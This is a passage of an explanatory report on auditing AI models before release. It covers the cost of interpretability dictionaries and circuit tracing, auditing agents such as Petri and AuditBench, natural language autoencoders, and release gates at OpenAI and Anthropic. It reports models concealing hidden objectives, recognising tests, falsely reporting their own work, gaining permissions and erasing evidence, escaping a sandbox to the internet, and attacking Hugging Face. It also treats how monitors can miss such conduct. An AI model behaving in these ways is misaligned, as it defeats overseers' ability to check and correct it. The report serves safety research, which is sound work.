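Training the dictionary on 8 billion tokens, at 5.6 billion operations per token, takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one ten-thousandth of the computation used in pretraining. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google processor, so a dictionary of this size would take them about a day. Running the 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens to produce the activations takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, three times as many as training the dictionary, but one run can supply activations for every layer and every dictionary.

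The full Gemma Scope set took 15% of pretraining computation, as much as about 1,400 dictionaries of this size. It covers three places in each layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion models, with several widths and values of λ. A developer auditing one model could use far fewer dictionaries. Training one for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take about 0.4% of pretraining computation.

These shares are small partly because the dictionaries are small. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. By the same formula, training a billion-feature dictionary at one layer of Gemma 2 9B on 16 billion tokens, as many as the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries used, would take 6.9 × 10²³ operations, 1.6 times as many as pretraining the model. Code that skips inactive features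 could reduce this by up to about a factor of six, since only the encoder's first pass has to process every feature. If Amodei's guess is roughly right, developers have ample compute to train dictionaries that cover a few per cent of a model's concepts, but not yet enough to train complete ones.

Storage looks like a bigger obstacle than computation. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations, and to train one dictionary at full speed they had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, involved storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. It also involved training over a trillion parameters in total.

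But much of this storage was a convenience for research. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations so that they could retrain dictionaries with new settings. They say that generating activations as needed makes more sense when the settings are known in advance. A company that repeats an established recipe for each release would know its settings in advance, at least until a new base model requires different ones.

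Much of the engineering also carries over. Lieberum and colleagues describe their work as a significant engineering challenge. For the second set, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) kept the same arrangement of processors for all the single-layer dictionaries. They also saved training time on the chat models by starting from the base models' dictionaries.

Actual release dates are less encouraging than the arithmetic. Google released Gemma 2 9B in late June 2024 and its dictionaries about five weeks later, but the dictionaries for Gemma 3 came nine months after the model. Neither team was working to a release deadline, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritized fundamental research on such tools, so a determined company could surely do better than nine months. Still, OpenAI released two flagships in a typical four-month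 period of 2026, and no developer has published full sets of dictionaries for frontier models at that pace.

### From features to a traced answer

An investigator who finds a worrying feature in the agent's closing message still doesn't know whether the feature affected what the agent did. Circuit tracing is meant to answer that. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

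They start by building a replacement model, a copy of the original in which readable features do part of the work. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each token separately. The researchers leave attention alone and train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Where an ordinary dictionary reconstructs its own input, a transcoder reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out. With h_k for the activation that enters the MLP at layer k, the features at that layer and the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ are

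f_k = σ(E_k h_k)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ f_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a series of near-copies in successive layers, which makes the result much easier to follow. But every pair of layers needs a separate decoder.

The replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. (The researchers tested only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher.)

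To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy. They fix the attention patterns at the values the original model used, and at each layer and token they add an error term that makes up whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It also lets them compute the direct influence of one feature on another by multiplication:

A = a × w

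Here a is how active the earlier feature is, and w is how strongly it affects the later one along all the direct paths between them. A feature's total input is the sum of A over everything that feeds into it. The researchers work backwards from the output, computing these influences one feature at a time, to build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its links are the values of A.

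About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A pruning program removes the nodes and links that contribute least to the output. With the default settings, it keeps one link in 500 and a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80% of the influence on the output. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

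People then label the features and group those that play the same role. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they sorted the features into groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They concluded that the model worked out the state before the capital, although it also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test this, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

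The computation for all this is affordable. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the larger one would cost about $11,500, and 64 processors could train it in two and a half days. Training it would use 1.6% as much computation as pretraining Gemma 2 9B.

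Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. The company hasn't published the training cost. If Haiku had the same number of layers and vector length as Gemma 2 9B, scaling up the estimate would give about 123,000 H100-hours, or $370,000. A thousand H100s would finish in about five days.

In a simple implementation, however, the computation for a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues brought this growth closer to proportional by skipping inactive features, but they still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained a related kind of dictionary that spans four layers.

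Anthropic (2025) released a library for tracing popular open models, with a web page where people can explore the results. Researchers outside the large companies can now generate graphs fairly easily without building their own tools, but somebody still has to read the graphs.

### The hours of reading

Anthropic says that people need a few hours to understand the circuits a model uses on a prompt of only tens of words. They spend some of this time labeling features. Features that respond to a particular word are easy to label, but the more abstract ones in the middle layers take more work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

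Human labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for features involved in two-digit addition, where they could test a feature on every possible sum, and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example passages alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be much worse for concepts such as refusal, which varies in too many ways for anyone to list every case.

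Many prompts give no useful answer even after this work. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. If every prompt takes three hours, including the failures, each satisfying account takes 12 hours on average, and a hundred take 1,200 hours, or three weeks for a team of ten. The figure may be lower, because an experienced reader can probably abandon an unproductive graph early.

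Tracing a hundred prompts will probably miss a rare fault. If the agent makes its password plan in one task out of 10,000, a random hundred tasks has a 1% chance of including one. Investigators therefore have to choose prompts where they expect trouble, which requires them to name some of the problem in advance. They can partly avoid this by running a dictionary over a large number of transcripts, looking for features that seem out of place, and tracing only those cases. The search then depends on the features' labels. At one minute each, people would need about 250 working years to label the 30 million features in Gemma Scope, so language models have to write nearly all of the labels.

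Agents are also hard to trace because their transcripts are long. An agent that takes 200 steps of 500 tokens produces 100,000 tokens, which at a hundred active features per token means 10 million nodes before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues can save computation by limiting the graph to the most influential features as they build it. But Anthropic says that tracing the thousands of words current models write while reasoning will require improvements in both the method and the way people interpret its results.

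Some of the failures matter more for safety than you would expect from the overall rate. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters and odd capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Attackers often write unusual prompts, which a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to reconstruct badly.

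Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the calculation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. An auditor trying to find out why the agent went back to the password file might learn just as little, because attention brings information forward from earlier in the transcript.

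A readable graph can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes experiments on a toy model with known workings. The transcoder replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs, and the penalty for active features favoured this replacement. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. An audit that relied on such a graph might miss the step that leads the model to conceal something.

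Suppressing features and watching the result protects against some of these errors. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of such changes reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked only the direction of the effect. Such tests are good evidence that the "Texas" features matter to the answer "Austin", but they would not rule out a second, hidden use of the same features.

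### Auditing games with human teams

The most direct evidence that people can find a fault without being told what it is comes from an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025 and published as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The organisers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, and four human teams then investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

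In reinforcement learning, developers use a reward model to grade answers in place of human raters. A reward model that favoured length, for instance, would teach the model being trained to pad its answers. The planted fault was a general aim to please the reward model, not just a single bad habit. It is a fair imitation of what worries Amodei, because a team could notice several odd habits and still not see what connected them.

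Amodei reports that multiple teams found the fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. This supports the central claim of the deep-audit view because the teams did not know what the fault was when they began. It does not show that the tools were necessary. Amodei says only that the exercise gave Anthropic practical experience and that the methods still need to scale.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if all four had succeeded, a method that works only 47% of the time would produce that result once in 20 games. The success rate decides how much a clean audit is worth. If p is the chance that a version has a serious hidden fault and q is the chance that auditors would find it, then the chance that a fault remains after they have found nothing is

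p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being flawed. A clean audit reduces that risk to 1.1% if the audit had a 90% chance of catching the flaw, but only to 5.6% if it had a 47% chance. A company that wants to rely on clean audits has to run enough auditing games to learn which detection rate is closer to its own, and each game needs a newly flawed model and investigators who have not seen it. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues helps by making a flawed model public, so that other groups can test their methods on the same flaw.

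An audit before release is also harder than the game. Teams in a game can stop once they have found the planted fault, but with a real model somebody has to decide how many hours of searching are enough. A fault that organisers train into a model is also likely to show up in many of its answers, whereas the password plan might occur only when an agent happens to come across a password file. (The game has a further gap as a test of audits: it had no sound model, so it could not show how often a team would accuse a model that had nothing wrong with it.)

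Preparing tools for a game also takes time. Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers used a model with hidden goals as a case study, and Ameisen and colleagues thank a colleague for training dictionaries on that model as part of the groundwork. Any team that relies on dictionaries has to include this preparation in the turnaround time of a release audit, which starts when the auditors receive the weights, whereas the clock in a game may start only when the tools are ready.

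### Which step is slow

Published figures allow a rough timetable. Suppose auditors receive a model the size of Gemma 2 9B and have 64 H100s. Training one dictionary for each of its 42 layers would take about 1,060 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on the whole cluster. Training a cross-layer transcoder would take another 60 hours on the cluster. Ten people would then need three weeks to produce a hundred satisfying explanations. The whole audit would take about 24 days. Computation accounts for a little over three of those days, so faster processors could shorten the audit by at most 13%.

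A frontier model would need far more computation, but its developer has far more processors and can divide the work among them. Storage and engineering are burdens the first time, but become smaller when the next version can use the same recipe. The time people spend reading the graphs doesn't fall in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues say that people take some time to become proficient with the program for exploring graphs, so a company can't double its audit capacity in the week before a release.

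A 24-day audit would fit within the usual two months between a company's flagships if the auditors got the final weights more than three weeks before release. But it would cover only a hundred prompts, most of them short. Tracing a thousand would take the same team 30 weeks, and the company would probably have released three or four more flagships by then. Anthropic suggests that AI systems could help people make sense of the graphs.

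## The case for automating the audit

Language models could do the reading and labelling that take up most of a deep audit much faster than people can, because a company can start a hundred copies of a model in minutes. Researchers at Anthropic are building AI agents to do this kind of work. If the agents do it well, the progress that brings new models sooner should also make audits faster.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives two reasons for automating audits. Unassisted people may fall behind as models arrive faster and each audit has more to cover. People can also play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent starts each game with no memory of the last one, so a company can repeat the game enough times to measure the agent's detection rate reliably.

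### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to examine a second model, the target. The simplest tools let it set the target's instructions, send messages and continue a conversation. Others let it write the first words of the target's answer, search the target's training data, or list the dictionary features active on a prompt. The agent tries some prompts, forms a hypothesis from the results, tests it, and repeats until it has used up its budget or is ready to report. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent formed the hypothesis from the target's internals that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with questions to the target.

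Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source program first released in October 2025, tests models through conversation alone. A person writes a seed instruction, such as "see whether the target keeps passwords it finds while tidying a shared drive". An auditor model then simulates the user and the output of every command the target model runs, so no real drive or password file is needed. Petri scores the transcripts, and people can read the highest-scoring ones first. Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 frontier models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse.

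Because Petri doesn't read activations, engineers can use it on a new version the day they receive it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *ANCHOR* (2026) applies automated auditing to agents that work from a command line, as the password-keeping agent does.

The target model may recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* describes an add-on that tests the model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

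### Success rates and the number of runs

Anthropic first tried its investigating agent on the hidden-objective game, which three of the four human teams had won. A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it committed to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% each would include at least one win 75% of the time, so either the agents tend to make the same mistakes or the combining step sometimes misses the right answer. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be inflated.

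Two other agents did narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of its runs, the tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a target model and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on many more flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. They then trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It wrote 25,000 tokens per run and finished with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

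| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model that gets the target to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't read the target's internals. Each uses a helper model that writes many prompts at once, runs them on the target and returns the results. When the agent had to use the same techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone.

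Tools that read or change activations helped only on the targets easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The agent often failed to use what these tools gave it. One target cheated on programming tests, and its dictionary showed features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On another target, which was sceptical of AI regulation, a dictionary raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight, while two of the helper-model tools raised them to 15.

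More runs can make up for a low success rate if somebody can recognise the right answer among the guesses. For a 95% chance of at least one success in independent runs, a company would need four runs at the 58% rate, seven at 35.5%, and 47 for a flaw that the agent finds once in 16 tries. The extra runs are cheap. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the text the agent writes costs about 13 cents a run. Reading tool outputs and running the target cost extra, but even at $10 a run, 47 runs would cost less than $500, and they can all run in parallel.

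Concealment is a bigger obstacle than cost. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. Agents succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these models, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A habit picked up in reinforcement learning probably resembles this case more than the easier one, in which the training data included documents describing the behaviour.

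It's also uncertain whether better models will make better auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better, but they tested only one auditor model. The models being audited are improving too, and a more capable model may be better at hiding a flaw.

### Turning activations into text

Trained researchers have to interpret the output of dictionaries and circuit tracing, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* points out. The information would be easier for a language model to use as ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces such text.

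A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser V receives one activation h, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

L = ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description written by V

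The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, with z as its input and h as its target. The verbaliser's chosen words don't change smoothly with small changes to its weights, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a reward of −L for each.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbaliser trained from scratch in this way wrote nonsense, so they first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation between activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

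The reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true. To see whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They took the description of the activation at the line break, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the real one made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

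### Findings from the audits of Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

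The researchers also measured how often the model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts. The model never mentioned a test on seven of those ten. It mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, where it had the chance to blackmail an engineer.

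The 5% threshold is close to the rate at which the same method flags ordinary coding work. It flagged two of 50 such transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and with so small a sample the true rate could be above 5%. Two further experiments make the finding more convincing. When the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the measured rate rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them.

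Later audits produced more specific findings. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (small stored programs). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model had not said so in its text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of the same model devised a way to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

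These are the published cases closest to the password plan. In the two Mythos cases, however, the record already showed the actions, and the NLA supplied only a motive, which nobody can check directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to auditing agents and had them play the hidden-objective game. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without searching the target's training data, which earlier agents had needed to do. Dictionaries trained on general text gave no reliable help. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual bad habits the agents found. It mainly helped them see what connected the habits. (The agent and the scoring differed from those of 2025, so these results can't be compared with the 42%.)

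### What the descriptions cost and how often they are wrong

Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the first training stage. The run used less than a sixth of the processor-hours estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B, a model a third of the size. If processor time grows in proportion to parameter count, a trillion-parameter model would need about 21,000 processor-hours, or $64,000, and 900 processors could finish in a day.

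The verbaliser is as large as the target model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading one token takes roughly as much computation as the target needs to write 500. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this is over four billion times the computation a linear probe needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

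Auditors would therefore have to sample from the 100,000 tokens of a 200-step agent task. If the password plan is active at 20 of those tokens, 50 random readings have a 1% chance of including one of them. Sampling probably explains why the NLA found less recognition in the blackmail test than the model openly expressed.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the cost by averaging the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. At 256 tokens per window, a 100,000-token transcript needs about 390 descriptions, which together are only about twice as long as the transcript. The wider windows helped reveal when a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had invented a fact, because the signs of invention ran through the whole passage. But they made it harder to recover a secret word from the model, because signs of the word showed up mostly at the start of its answer. A plan that lasts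 a few tokens would probably also be harder to detect with wider windows.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. They found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The figures for small open models are worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the share of claims that a judge model rated as plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. A second NLA, which Zhang and Turner deliberately started on implausible descriptions, rebuilt activations almost as well, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

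Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are flawed as a method because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï tested this on one released NLA, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a copy with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test covered only 35 conversations, and the changed claims were all about the text, which an auditor could look up.

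Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved the accuracy of a verbaliser's descriptions by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues train their verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations that would fit what it writes, and report that this slows the growth of false claims (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). Both groups judged accuracy by claims they could check against the text, but a claim that the model plans to use a password later cannot be checked this way.

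The descriptions appear to contain more than a summary of the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Auditors can therefore use NLAs to suggest what to investigate and rely on other methods for proof, as Anthropic did when it found the mistranslated training examples.

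### Auditors that share the model's flaws

If Anthropic uses one Claude model to audit another, both may have learned the same flaw from similar training. The auditor might then miss the flaw, or notice it and leave it out of the report. A reader who commented on Anthropic's post about its auditing agents asked whether a misaligned model would find or report misalignment in itself or its successor.

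*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) measures a version of the first problem in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Oracles trained on activations from models that were hiding a secret word became blind to that particular word. In the hidden-objective game, the NLA still described the flawed model's objective, although that model had learned to conceal it. An NLA starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it might seem even more exposed to this problem than an oracle.

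Developers can also use an auditor from another company. AuditBench used a Claude model to investigate versions of Llama, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's public models. Conversation tests are easy to arrange between companies, but a rival would need access to the weights to read activations. Models from different families may still share flaws because they learn from much of the same text. None of these studies tested whether an auditor would deliberately leave out a flaw it shared with the target.

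### Reports that people still have to check

The agents' success rates hold in practice only if someone can tell a correct finding from a wrong one. Sixteen AuditBench runs produce 160 guesses about one model. At 15 minutes each, they would take a person 40 hours to check. That is a full working week, though far less than the 1,200 hours for a hundred traced prompts. Another model could merge duplicates and discard weak guesses, but it would sometimes discard a correct one. People also had to review the transcripts of Anthropic's conversation agent, and no study here reports how long such reviews take.

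False accusations matter as much as missed flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent audit five models together. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and cleared the two sound ones. Two sound models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all sound models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The sabotaging models were also easier to find than the AuditBench models, because Anthropic had not trained them to hide their behavior.

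### Rebuilding the tools for each version

Unlike Petri, tools that read activations may need to be trained again for each version of a model. Training an NLA in a day and a half would fit between weekly checkpoints, if a company could match that time for a frontier model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole process may be too slow and expensive at that scale, although they did complete it for Opus 4.6.

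NLAs transferred well between versions fine-tuned from the same model, but this was not studied carefully. If it holds, one NLA could serve several releases built on the same base. A company could also shorten the training. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all the measures improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds, after which some continued to rise while others fell.

Another approach is to keep the reader and retrain only the part that connects it to the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does this with an adapter, a small network that translates the target's activations into a form the reader can use. The researchers trained a reader on Llama, froze it, and trained a new adapter for a Qwen model. The frozen reader answered questions about Qwen's activations as well as a reader trained fully for Qwen. Adapters also make it easier to use a reader from a different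 model family than the target. But the test inputs were no more than 64 tokens long, and the questions were about the text, not hidden plans.

When a new model has a different architecture, engineers may have to do more than retrain their monitoring tools. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the researchers had to modify their training program before they could build an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, which uses a different mix of attention layers. Engineers may also have to choose again which layer to read. In the hidden-objective game, an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model described the objective, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through described only some of the resulting habits.

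## The case for making releases wait for the audit

A company that can't audit a flagship model in two months could also release flagships less often. Its managers choose the release dates, so they can make each release wait for the audit. Anthropic's chief executive now argues for something close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have. Under his proposal, training would continue, but more slowly.

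The argument depends on what developers would do with the extra time. Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying them would have taught researchers little about the faults that come with those abilities. He calls current models, which do have these faults, a gold mine of insight. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

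Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new safety requirements slow its releases. The company now reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to internal use, and again before public release.

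A delay of a few weeks lets auditors finish checking one model with the tools they have. The delay of a year or two that Amodei wants would also let researchers improve the tools.

### What waiting does to the schedule

If each release waits for its audit, every model reaches the public later by the length of the audit. The company can still release flagship models as often as before if an audit takes no longer than the interval between them, because its engineers work on the next model while the auditors check the last. With OpenAI's median interval of 56 days, a 24-day audit would delay each flagship by 24 days without reducing the number released per year. With one team of auditors, a ten-week audit would stretch the interval to 70 days.

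Audits that find faults take longer. Let s be the share of audits that send a model back and r the number of days a repair takes. If each repaired model needs a new audit with the same chance of failing, the average wait is

(a + s × r) / (1 − s)

If repairs take two weeks and a 24-day audit sends back a quarter of models, the average wait is 37 days. If it sends back half, the average is 62 days, longer than the interval between flagships, and a single team would fall behind.

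### What has held models back

OpenAI's oldest formal release gate depends on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which criticises OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can supposedly halt a release.

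On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said its concern came from this finding and the Hugging Face attack (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and it put its largest planned run on hold. One large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI met new requirements (eWeek, *GPT-6 Astra*).

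Reading activations is now one of the conditions for such runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If an alert points to a serious security violation and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computation of the models it monitors. Linear probes would account for almost none of that, so most of it presumably comes from the models that review what the probes flag.

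In September, this system caught a model in training that had used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's address directory, to reach the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The probes may have raised the first alarm, but a model reading the agent's commands could also have noticed an attempt to reach the internet.

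OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports, citing the company's head of safety systems, that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had or had not done and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Auditors can find both faults by comparing the model's reports with its actions, but the password-keeping agent would pass that comparison because its report is true.

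Shelving the model had little visible effect on the release schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the news broke, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was about as long as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

The replacement was not clearly better behaved than the model it followed. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Leaving out obstacles resembles the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI must have judged that this fault was milder or that other results outweighed it.

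A release gate that relies on behaviour becomes less dependable as models get better at recognising tests. *How we measure alignment* describes OpenAI's use of fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. All three methods judge a model mainly by what it does. Fixed tests still seem somewhat informative, because in one OpenAI study the models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use. But a clean result would be stronger evidence if auditors could check from the activations whether the model had taken the situation for a test.

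Anthropic has also held models back. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had tested that model further. Some of Anthropic's published classifiers use probes, so the pause on releases may have depended partly on reading activations. But better misuse classifiers would not help auditors find a plan the model formed itself.

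### Safety cases for training runs

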